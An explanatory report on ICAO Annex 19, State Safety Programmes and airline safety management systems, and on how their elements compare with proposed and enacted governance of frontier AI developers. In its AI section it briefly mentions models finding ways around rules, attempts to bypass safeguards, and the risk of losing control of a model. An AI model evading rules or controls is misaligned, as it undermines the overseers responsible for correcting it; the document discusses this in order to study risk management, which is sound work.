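# ICAO Annex 19 and State Safety Programmes as a Model for AI Safety Management

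## What does Annex 19 require of governments and aviation companies?

Annex 19 is the part of international aviation law that deals with safety management. It requires each government to run a State Safety Programme (SSP), an integrated set of laws, policies, processes and activities for managing aviation safety nationally. Airlines, aircraft makers, air traffic services and certain other companies must each run a Safety Management System (SMS), a systematic way of finding and controlling the dangers in their own work. Governments oversee the companies, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments do so. Writers on AI governance have proposed applying parts of this arrangement to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to the governments that would supervise them.

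### How an ICAO rule binds a state

ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets common standards for civil aviation, lists 193 member states. The Convention on International Civil Aviation of 7 December 1944, usually called the Chicago Convention, established the agency. Under Article 37, ICAO's Council adopts the detailed rules as numbered annexes to the treaty.

The annexes contain two kinds of rules. A Standard uses "shall", and states must follow it or notify ICAO that they do not. A Recommended Practice uses "should", and states agree only to try to follow it.

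ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which contains the latest changes and the letter sent to governments with them, illustrates the procedure. The Council adopted the amendment on 23 June 2025. Under Article 90, governments then had until 4 November 2025 to register disapproval. Only a majority of them could have blocked any part of the amendment, and ICAO counted those that did not reply as approving. The amendment took legal effect in November 2025 and became applicable on 26 November 2026, the date from which national rules should match it.

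A government that does not object to an amendment can still depart from it. Article 38 of the treaty requires a state to notify ICAO of any difference between its own rules or practice and a Standard, whether the national rule is stricter, weaker, different in kind or missing. ICAO then informs other states of the difference. In the letter, ICAO describes Standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has notified no difference. ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly found the timeliness of notifications "not entirely satisfactory".

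Before 2013, the rules on safety management were spread across six annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes. A 2006 meeting of the heads of national aviation authorities and a 2010 high-level safety conference both recommended a dedicated annex. According to the second edition of ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), ICAO gathered the rules together to focus governments on integrating their safety work and to make the rules easier to develop. The first edition mostly rearranged existing text. Amendment 1 made larger changes in 2016, merging the older rules on state oversight with the State Safety Programme (SSP) and turning guidance on protecting safety data into binding rules.

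### The State Safety Programme

An SSP has four components: policy, objectives and resources; risk management; assurance; and promotion. ICAO treats eight "critical elements" of state safety oversight as the programme's foundation. Oversight here means only checking that people and companies comply with aviation law. The SSP also requires the government to look for hazards across its whole aviation system and manage them itself.

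The UK's published SSP, the Department for Transport's *Aviation* (2025), is one example, though it follows the rules that applied before Amendment 2. It covers the UK, Crown Dependencies such as Jersey, and Overseas Territories such as Bermuda and the Falkland Islands. Each aviation authority has its own programme under the national one.

**Policy, objectives and resources** covers five of the eight critical elements. A state must have an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records. It also needs specific operating regulations, and authorities with adequate money and staff. It must set qualifications for its technical personnel and give them guidance, tools and safety-critical information. In the UK, the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) develop proposals for legislation together, Parliament decides, and the CAA enforces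 the result. The Director General of Civil Aviation, a senior official in the department, answers to ICAO for the whole programme and chairs a State Safety Board, where the heads of the relevant bodies meet every six months. Amendment 2 made it a Standard, rather than a Recommended Practice, for states to set a national safety policy and objectives and to use a proper method to work out how many oversight staff they need.

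**Risk management** contains two more critical elements. The state must license or certify people and organisations before they operate, and it must resolve the safety issues it finds, with enforcement if necessary. This component also covers accident investigation, the legal requirement for companies to run an SMS, and the state's own search for hazards. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is an independent unit within the transport department, and its chief inspector reports directly to the Secretary of State. The State Safety Board can set up temporary groups for hazards that affect several parts of the system, and one examined the risk from lithium batteries. Since Amendment 2, states must have documented processes for managing such national risks, and ICAO recommends that they periodically review risks from emerging issues.

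The last critical element, surveillance, belongs to **assurance**. The state must continually inspect, audit and monitor those who already hold approvals. It must also measure the safety of its aviation system as a whole, using safety performance indicators such as the rate of a given type of incident. (Before Amendment 2 introduced these indicators, each state had to set a single "acceptable level of safety performance" instead.) States must now evaluate whether their safety actions worked, and ICAO recommends a process for managing the risks from changes at the national level.

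**Promotion** has no critical element beneath it. It consists of communicating the programme and encouraging a good safety culture among aviation companies and others who affect safety. These duties, too, were only Recommended Practices before Amendment 2.

A state can document all of these parts well before they work. The Department for Transport says it is still developing ways to assure the programme across the whole UK system, and it acknowledges that some of its authorities are further along than others in using data to direct their oversight. ICAO describes implementing an SSP as a gradual process.

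### The Safety Management System

Annex 19 requires certain companies, which it calls service providers, to run an SMS. They include international commercial airlines, the maintenance firms that serve them, and flight schools whose training exposes them to operational risk. The requirement also covers organisations that design or manufacture aircraft, engines or propellers, as well as air traffic services and certified airports. Amendment 2 added certified heliports, operators authorised to fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally, and their maintenance firms. The amendment also invites governments to extend the requirement to other sectors, such as ground handling, where they think the risk justifies it.

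The required framework has four components and twelve elements. ICAO groups them as follows:

| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety policy, objectives and resources | Management commitment; accountability and responsibilities; key safety personnel; emergency response planning; documentation |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; risk assessment and mitigation |
| Safety assurance | Performance measurement and monitoring; management of change; continual improvement |
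| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication |

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines the accountable executive as "a single, identifiable person" responsible for the performance of the safety management system (SMS). This person signs the safety policy and is accountable for the SMS whatever other jobs they hold. They may delegate tasks, but Annex 19 does not let them delegate accountability. A separate safety manager runs the SMS day to day and may have other duties if these create no conflict of interest. The company must also define which levels of management may accept which risks.

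A company must identify hazards both reactively, by learning from accidents and incidents, and proactively, by looking for trouble in flight data, audits and staff reports. That makes internal reporting essential. The safety policy must include reporting procedures and state which behaviour is unacceptable and when disciplinary action will not apply. Under Amendment 2, a company must also look for hazards at its boundaries with other organisations. The manual's example is an aircraft being turned around at a gate while several firms' staff and vehicles work around it.

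Management of change covers the dangers a company creates by changing what it does. An airline that introduces a new aircraft type, for example, must identify how the change could affect safety and manage the resulting risks. Assurance requires the company to measure its safety performance, track progress towards its objectives and check that its risk controls work. Promotion means training people for their part in the system and explaining why procedures have changed.

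### One hazard through the risk matrix

Annex 19 requires companies to assess risks but doesn't prescribe a formula. Companies usually use a risk matrix, and the manual (Doc 9859) includes a sample. ICAO planned a fifth edition for the end of 2025, but its guidance page still has the fourth, from 2018.

The manual uses a fifteen-knot wind as an example. The wind helps aircraft take off and land when it blows straight down the runway, but when it blows across the runway it is a hazard, meaning a condition that could contribute to an accident. The possible consequences are that a pilot loses sideways control, the aircraft runs off the side of the runway and, at worst, people die. The safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of those consequences, so the airline has to distinguish the hazard from its consequences before it can score the risk.

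Probability runs from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable), and severity from A (catastrophic, with multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft) to E (negligible). Combining the manual's matrix with its table of tolerability gives this:

| Probability | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
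| 4: Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1: Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Suppose an airline serves an exposed coastal airport where several of its pilots have reported struggling to stay on the runway centreline. The safety team judges that a runway excursion is "likely to occur sometimes", which is a 4 for likelihood. It expects serious injury and major damage to equipment, which is a B for severity. The combined rating, 4B, is intolerable, so the airline must reduce the risk at once or stop the activity.

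The airline might set a lower crosswind limit for that airport and send flights elsewhere when the wind exceeds it. If this makes an excursion unlikely but still possible, the score falls to 3B, which is tolerable, though a manager may have to formally accept the remaining risk. A score of 2B is also tolerable. The risk becomes acceptable without further work only at 1B, where an excursion is almost inconceivable. The airline could also try to make an excursion less harmful, but ICAO notes that reducing likelihood is easier and more common.

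Two competent teams could reach different decisions about the same wind if they chose different severity letters. ICAO tells users to consider the worst foreseeable situation, and if a team thinks an excursion could kill many people, the severity is A. The new crosswind limit would then leave the airline at 3A, which is still intolerable, and no reduction in probability would improve the rating beyond "tolerable". The probability scale also requires judgement. Its categories use phrases such as "has occurred rarely" and "not known to have occurred", which are informative for an airline with a long record of flights but much less so for anyone without one. ICAO presents the tables as examples for each organisation to adapt, so a regulator has to examine a company's scales to understand its scores.

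### How the two levels connect

Each company's SMS must be acceptable to a particular state. For an airline, this is the state where it has its principal place of business, and for an aircraft designer, it is the state with jurisdiction over the design organisation. Amendment 2 also requires states to assess each service provider's SMS periodically and to monitor its safety performance, whereas the earlier text only recommended a periodic review of performance. States must direct their inspections towards the areas of greatest concern, and they can use the results of SMS assessments to identify those areas. A company with weak hazard reporting or worsening indicators should therefore be inspected more.

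Governments can also spot patterns across companies that no single company can see. One airline's crosswind reports may look like a training problem, while similar reports from five airlines suggest a problem with the airport. In the 2016 edition, the purpose of the state's own data analysis was to find "systemic and cross-cutting hazards" that individual companies might miss. The amended rules still require states to analyse data for hazards at the national level.

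The state also needs a policy setting out when a company with an SMS may resolve certain safety issues internally, to the authority's satisfaction. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation for governments in the Middle East, marks this provision as upgraded from a recommendation to a Standard. The policy is now called a "surveillance policy" instead of an "enforcement policy". Under the UK's guidelines, for example, when a company with an SMS breaks a rule unintentionally, the authority should work with the company to fix the problem within a reasonable time, and should consider escalating if that fails. This leniency does not apply to companies that deliberately conceal a breach, offend repeatedly or fail to maintain an acceptable SMS.

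This discretion saves inspectors' time and gives companies a reason to be open. But an authority that cannot tell a working SMS from a well-written manual will leave problems with a company that is not solving them. The main safeguard is the periodic assessments, and their quality depends on the people who carry them out.

Companies remain responsible for safety under these requirements. A note in Annex 19 states that its provisions are not intended to transfer the service provider's responsibilities to the state, and ICAO's online guidance describes service providers as "legally responsible for the safety of their products and services". An airline cannot defend a bad decision about crosswinds by pointing out that the regulator had accepted its SMS.

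### Protecting reports and the people who make them

The crosswind example depends on pilots admitting that they nearly lost control of an aircraft, which they are unlikely to do if the admission can end their careers. States must therefore run a voluntary reporting system alongside mandatory reporting, and protect the voluntary reports and their sources. Protection for mandatory reports is only a Recommended Practice.

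Where protection applies, the state must ensure that nobody uses the data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings, discloses it to the public, or uses it for any purpose other than safety. A competent authority, which may be a court, can make an exception in three situations:

- The facts reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity.
- Release is necessary for the proper administration of justice, and its benefits outweigh the likely damage to future reporting.
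- Release is necessary for maintaining or improving safety, and its benefits pass the same test.

A state may always use protected data for preventive or corrective measures. For example, it could restrict landings at the coastal airport based on the pilots' reports, but it ordinarily may not use those reports to punish the pilots.

Annex 19 requires states with freedom-of-information laws to exempt voluntarily supplied safety data from disclosure. When an authority releases protected data, it must remove identities, publish only summaries, or comply with privacy law. Outsiders therefore see little of the evidence on which regulators act. They see slightly more in the UK, where an independent charity called CHIRP takes confidential reports and publishes anonymised findings.

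### Overseeing a company and certifying a product

These duties concern how organisations manage safety. Product certification is a separate activity, in which an authority examines a particular design, such as a new airliner, and approves it by issuing a type certificate. Annex 8, on airworthiness, contains the technical rules for certification. Under Annex 19, the organisation holding the certificate must also have an SMS.

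An aircraft maker faces both certification of its designs and assessment of its safety management system (SMS). To certify a design, the authority wants evidence that the wing, engine installation and control system meet the airworthiness requirements. When it assesses the SMS, it looks at whether engineers can report concerns, whether managers assess the risks of a design change, and who is accountable for the result. A company with poor safety management can hold a valid certificate for a sound aircraft, and a well-run company can submit a design that fails. ICAO treats compliance with the rules for licences, certificates and approvals as the foundation of a company's SMS, so the SMS does not replace certification.

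People who call for "FAA-style" regulation of AI, after the US Federal Aviation Administration, often mean that a government agency should test and approve each powerful model before release, which is product certification. Under an arrangement modelled on Annex 19, the agency would examine how the developer finds, assesses and controls risks throughout its work, including between releases. The government would also have to run a safety programme of its own.

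## Has the arrangement made flying safer?

Airline accidents have become rarer since Annex 19 first applied in November 2013, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from State Safety Programmes (SSPs) or Safety Management Systems (SMSs). Accident rates were already falling, many governments still struggle with basic oversight, and Boeing had an SMS when one of its new aircraft lost a panel in flight.

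### What an ICAO audit measures

ICAO has audited governments since 1999 through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). Its auditors cover eight areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes. They ask several hundred standard questions, each tied to one of the eight critical elements of state oversight, and ask for evidence to support the answers. A typical question is whether the authority has a training programme for its inspectors and follows it.

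The resulting score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is a simple percentage:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 400 satisfactory answers to 580 applicable questions scores 69%. Every question has the same weight, so a missing guidance document lowers a state's score as much as a failure to fix a known danger.

After the audit, the state has 45 days to comment on the draft report. It then submits a plan for correcting each problem, and ICAO checks the evidence once the state reports that it has finished, according to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025). States also assess themselves between audits. ICAO uses these unverified self-assessments to decide which states to visit next, and other states can see them only with the government's consent.

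The world average was 67.71% at the end of 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and ICAO reported in July 2026 that it had reached 69%. The weakest technical area in the 2024 figures was accident investigation, at 56.05%. Among the critical elements, states did worst at resolving safety issues (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%) and maintaining qualified technical staff (63.21%). Unlike passing an aviation law, these jobs need money and experienced people every year.

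States vary widely around the average. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have both scored above 95%, while six states had nine unresolved "significant safety concerns" between them at the end of 2024: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO uses that label for an urgent failure of government oversight. ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains that the label does not necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

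The score mainly measures basic oversight, and none of these figures shows how many states have a working SSP. ICAO has assessed SSPs in separate exercises. It planned two trial audits covering both oversight and SSPs for 2025, and aimed to use the combined method everywhere in 2026. Until it does, a government can have an excellent score without an ICAO auditor having examined how well it finds and manages hazards across its aviation system.

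ICAO also has limited capacity for audits. In 2025 it carried out 15 safety audits and six validation missions, which check progress since an earlier audit, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. At that pace, auditing all 193 member states once would take almost 13 years, although ICAO gives priority to those where it sees more risk. Its roster has 114 auditors, and the programme depends on staff lent by governments. ICAO acknowledges that retirements and a frozen budget make the workload hard to sustain. Between 2022 and 2024, it also postponed ten audit activities at states' request.

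### What happens to a state that falls short

When ICAO identifies a significant safety concern, it tells the other member states, which can then decide how to respond. The heaviest practical penalties come from governments that control access to valuable markets.

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. The programme covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats there through partnerships with American airlines. Assessors compare the authority's work with ICAO standards on licensing, operations and airworthiness, and put the country in Category 1 if it meets them or Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on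 those carriers' flights under American flight codes.

The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. In the meantime, Mexican airlines could not open new routes to their largest foreign market, and Delta had to remove its code from Aeroméxico's flights. The downgrade was for the government's shortcomings, but it restricted the airlines, which gave them a reason to press for a better-run regulator. The European Union instead bans unsafe airlines from its airspace, and it can ban every airline overseen by an authority it does not trust.

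This pressure works best on countries whose airlines want to fly to America or Europe, and hardly at all on others. It also targets basic oversight. The FAA downgrades countries for problems such as unqualified inspectors or poor certification, so a government with competent inspectors and a weak SSP faces little risk of a downgrade.

In 2026 ICAO also worked on the enforcement of Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, which obliges governments to make aircraft follow the rules of the air and to act against people who break them. An ICAO task force had surveyed states on how they implement the article, and in October ICAO described enforcement as "inconsistent", with poor coordination between countries. According to *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, a news item from the aviation research firm CAPA, ICAO's Legal Committee proposed guidance on the article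 and a platform through which governments could report suspected violations to each other. The ICAO Council has yet to review the proposals. Annex 19, which the proposals do not cover, also depends on national authorities that vary in their willingness to enforce common rules.

### Accident rates before and after 2013

ICAO's figures for scheduled commercial flights give the following trend:

| Year | Accidents per million departures |
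|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.2 |
| 2012 | 3.2 |
| 2013 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 1.87 |
| 2024 | 2.56 |
| 2025 | 2.2 |

The figures up to 2019 come from ICAO's annual safety reports of the time, those for 2023 and 2024 come from ICAO (2025), and the last figure comes from ICAO's 2026 announcement. The oldest reports also included some smaller aircraft, so the comparison is approximate.

The rate fell by a third between 2011 and 2013, before Annex 19 could have had much effect, and by about a fifth over the next twelve years. These figures do not prove the annex useless, because the periods before and after 2013 cannot be cleanly compared. The first edition mostly rearranged existing rules, so some airlines and governments were practising safety management well before 2013, while others began long afterwards.

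A single year's results can also mislead. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, noted that the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths. Even the fall in fatal accidents could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed at an average of seven fatal accidents a year, there would be ten or more in about one year in six, and four or fewer about as often.

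The answer also depends on which statistics are used. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts accidents differently and found 51 in 2025, against ICAO's 85. IATA's rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights was lower than in 2024 but slightly above its five-year average of 1.27.

Many other things changed over the period. Airlines replaced older aircraft, and equipment that warns pilots of nearby terrain or other aircraft became more capable and more common. Simulator training improved. Traffic collapsed during the pandemic and then recovered with a different mix of routes and crews.

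Some of the most useful parts of an SMS are much older than the SMS itself. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for more than 45 years, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024), by an expert committee advising the US government. The system became the model for many of the reporting schemes inside company SMSs, and pilots, controllers, mechanics and others sent it over 106,000 confidential reports in 2023. American airlines, unions and the FAA have also spent more than 15 years building a system for pooling safety data.

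These influences are hard to separate in the American record. No passenger died in an accident on one of the larger US airlines between February 2009 and April 2018. A 2015 FAA rule required those airlines to have an SMS by 2018, so SMSs were not compulsory for most of this period. They may still have contributed, because several airlines had started using them voluntarily, but Congress had also tightened the rules on pilot experience and training in 2010.

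### Studies of SMS effectiveness

The ideal study would randomly assign some airlines to adopt an SMS and compare their accidents with those of the rest, but no regulator would allow that for a safety requirement. Crashes are also too rare to measure the effect at a single airline. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and a fatal accident rate of 0.2 per million flights would average one fatal accident every ten years. If an SMS halved the risk, the average would be one every twenty years, so a decade without a crash would be unremarkable with or without the SMS.

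Researchers therefore use weaker designs. Some compare companies with and without an SMS, but a company that adopts one early may already be better run. Others compare injuries before and after an SMS is introduced, but injury rates may be falling for other reasons. Others ask employees about safety where they work, but employees' opinions are only an indirect measure of accident risk.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents, published a systematic review of this research in 2012. It found that well-implemented safety management systems were associated with better safety performance, particularly where the organisation had put effort into them. But it found little good evidence from industries where the aim is to prevent rare disasters, and no agreement on which components contribute most. Management commitment and good communication appeared to influence employees'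 attitudes to safety.

An earlier systematic review, by Lynda Robson and colleagues in 2007, covered similar systems for protecting workers in many industries. Most results were favourable, but the reviewers considered the studies too few and too weak to support a recommendation for or against the systems.

These reviews make it plausible that a serious SMS helps. But their evidence is much stronger for everyday workplace injuries than for airline crashes, and it comes from companies rather than governments. The effect of an SSP is harder to test, because there are fewer than 200 governments to compare, and those with strong SSPs also tend to have richer airlines, newer aircraft and better-paid inspectors.

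ICAO itself relied on reasoning when it amended Annex 19 in 2025. In the impact assessment it sent to governments, ICAO described the safety impact of each group of changes as "positive", for example because clearer rules would be easier to follow. It did not estimate how many accidents the changes would prevent.

### Why ICAO dropped the acceptable level of safety performance

The same amendment removed the requirement for each state to set an acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP). That requirement would have made an SSP easier to judge, because in principle a government would decide what level of safety was acceptable, publish it and measure itself against it.

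Governments struggled to set the level. An ICAO conference in 2018 recommended a review, and ICAO cites the "challenges faced by States" as a reason for the change. According to a note in the old text, a state could achieve its ALoSP by implementing an SSP, applying existing safety rules, and having indicators and targets that showed effective management. The note did not specify what level of risk was acceptable. A small state's accident record is also a poor guide to its current risk, because the state has few flights and may have had no fatal accidents in twenty years.

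The indicators that replaced the ALoSP track progress towards a state's safety objectives. States can supplement them with qualitative evidence and need numerical targets only "where appropriate". A state worried about runway excursions, for example, might track unstable landing approaches and combine the data with inspectors' findings. ICAO also dropped its recommendation that each state ensure companies' own indicators and targets are acceptable to the state.

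The new duties are more realistic, but they also let a government more easily choose measures that make it look good. They will not produce useful data quickly either, because ICAO expects the aviation community to need two to five years to develop the necessary skills and find meaningful indicators.

### Boeing's safety management system

Boeing is the hardest case for supporters of SMSs, because it had one and a plane with a basic manufacturing error still entered passenger service. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, the company had agreed to develop the system, which it later ran under the agency's voluntary programme. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an independent expert review of Boeing's safety culture.

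The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people, and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks. An auditor who read only those procedures would have missed most of the problems the panel found. Many employees did not understand their part in the system, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The panel also described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

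The panel was not investigating the accident that had happened a few weeks earlier. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that nearby rivets could be repaired, but nobody created the required record of its removal, so nothing prompted an inspection after it was put back.

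In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. The company had known of problems with that process for years, and its corrections had not worked. The NTSB also judged the voluntary SMS inadequate because, in the two years before the accident, it had not proactively identified and reduced risks and had lacked formal FAA oversight.

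The NTSB also named the FAA's oversight as a contributing factor, because the agency's inspections and audit planning had failed to identify Boeing's repeated violations and make the company fix them. The FAA examined production for six weeks after the accident and found multiple instances in which Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had allegedly broken quality-control requirements. Closer oversight before the accident might well have revealed these too.

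The first edition of ICAO's Annex 19 called for SMSs at aircraft manufacturers in 2013. The FAA, one of the world's most capable regulators, didn't extend its SMS rule to manufacturers until April 2024, more than a decade late. The extension covers companies that hold both the design approval and the production approval for the same aircraft, engine or propeller, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

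Defenders of the model can fairly argue that Boeing was not a proper test of it, because the company's SMS was immature and voluntary, and the FAA could not enforce it as it would a regulation. A mandatory system with regular assessments might have forced managers to ask why workers kept failing to document the removal of parts.

Critics are right on one point, since Boeing's mandatory quality system failed alongside its voluntary SMS. The quality system was well established, FAA inspectors oversaw it, and Boeing's production approval required it to include procedures for controlling exactly this kind of work. The 2024 rule lets the FAA demand a better SMS from Boeing, but FAA inspectors will still have to notice when factory practice departs from the manual and insist on a correction that works.

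## Could an AI developer run a safety management system like an airline's?

An AI developer could copy most of an airline's Safety Management System (SMS). It could name an accountable executive, protect staff who report problems and assess the risks of each major change. The largest developers already have legal duties or public commitments to do much of this. Risk assessment is harder to copy, because an airline can rate the risk of a crosswind using data from decades of flights, whereas a developer must judge dangers that may never have occurred, in a product whose workings it only partly understands.

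### Proposals that borrow from aviation

The most detailed proposal is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written largely by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit. It divides a developer's work into four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, and turns it into pairs of measurable thresholds. A "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on hacking tests, measures danger. A "key control indicator", such as how often attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed, measures how well the safeguards work. When a model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold. If they can't, development stops until they can.

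In a hypothetical example, a developer must maintain a specified level of information security once its model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The aim is to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The paper acknowledges that linking a test score to a real-world probability in this way is still difficult.

Their governance component resembles an SMS more closely. A named senior manager is responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer challenges those managers but does not make the risky decisions, and the board and independent auditors check both. The paper also recommends aviation's "just culture", in which staff can report problems without retaliation.

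All of this belongs to the half of Annex 19 that applies to companies. But Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, and they cite as precedent the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That limit comes from certifying aircraft designs, so their proposal borrows from certification as well as from safety management.

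*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI could learn from aviation's adoption of safety management systems. It describes how, between the late 1990s and the 2010s, companies that had mainly shown compliance with fixed rules also had to start looking for hazards and estimating how likely and severe the consequences would be. Aviation kept the fixed rules, however. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, no matter how improbable that is.

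Touzet and colleagues want AI to have both a safety management system (SMS) and product certification. Developers would model how a hazard could lead to harm, independent experts would audit this modelling, and regulators would compare the results with a set tolerance before allowing deployment. The modelling is part of an SMS, and the regulators' decision is product certification.

The authors concede that fixed rules are mostly not feasible for AI at present. Engineers can list the accidents that a reactor or an aircraft must survive, but nobody can write a complete list for a system that people use for almost anything. Models also find ways around rules, and some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a model, cannot be tested directly. The authors therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

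In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from voluntary schemes in aviation and four from nuclear power. They use these lessons to make five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. They conclude that such schemes can direct developers' own expertise and money toward safety. An article in Gizmodo suggests an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which American companies and government agencies study safety data together.

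These ideas draw on aviation's cooperation on safety rather than on the safety management system itself. Aviation's voluntary schemes also developed alongside regulators who could ground an aircraft or revoke a licence, so their success is weaker evidence that voluntary schemes would work without such a regulator.

### Which duties are law?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with those duties. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Act in some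 other way, as Meta chose to do in 2025.

The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. They include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organisation, explains that under the Code, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

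California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is also law. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets each company choose its own risk thresholds, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

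In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI agreed to four layers of control. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

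*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone outside it had judged whether its controls were adequate.

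### The twelve elements compared

The table sets the twelve elements of an aviation SMS against these three documents.

| SMS element | EU Code (voluntary route to legal compliance) | SB 53 (law) | White House accord (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Leaders promote a healthy risk culture | No specific duty | Senior executives signed |
| Accountability and responsibilities | Defined roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Framework describes internal governance | Board committee oversees controls and audits |
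| Key safety personnel | Staff and resources for those roles | No specific duty | Internal safety team |
| Emergency response planning | Process for handling serious incidents | Framework describes response to critical incidents | Only a general duty to fix problems |
| Documentation | Framework, model reports and records | Published framework and release reports | Roadmap and internal standards |
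| Hazard identification | Structured search for systemic risks | Assessment of dangerous capabilities | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Acceptance criteria and safeguards | Thresholds and safeguards chosen by the company | Internal controls |
| Performance measurement and monitoring | Monitoring after release | Framework describes use of outside assessors | Internal team and outside auditor |
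| Management of change | Updated report after material changes | New report for substantially modified models | None |
| Continual improvement | Regular framework reviews | Yearly framework review | Regular meetings on best practice |
| Training and education | Information on whistleblower policy | Notice of whistleblower rights | None |
| Safety communication | Internal reporting channels | Anonymous channel, with updates to the person reporting | Reports to the board committee |

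A developer that signed the Code and followed it carefully would have something close to an SMS on paper. Its weakest area would be training. An airline must train everyone whose work affects safety to do their part in the system, but none of the three documents contains such a general duty.

None of them requires an accountable executive in aviation's sense either. The Code spreads responsibility across defined roles, and the accord relies on a board committee. Both approaches are sensible, but neither makes one person answerable for the whole system even when that person delegates work. The documents also don't require a company to look for hazards at its boundaries with other organisations, such as cloud providers and businesses that build products on a model.

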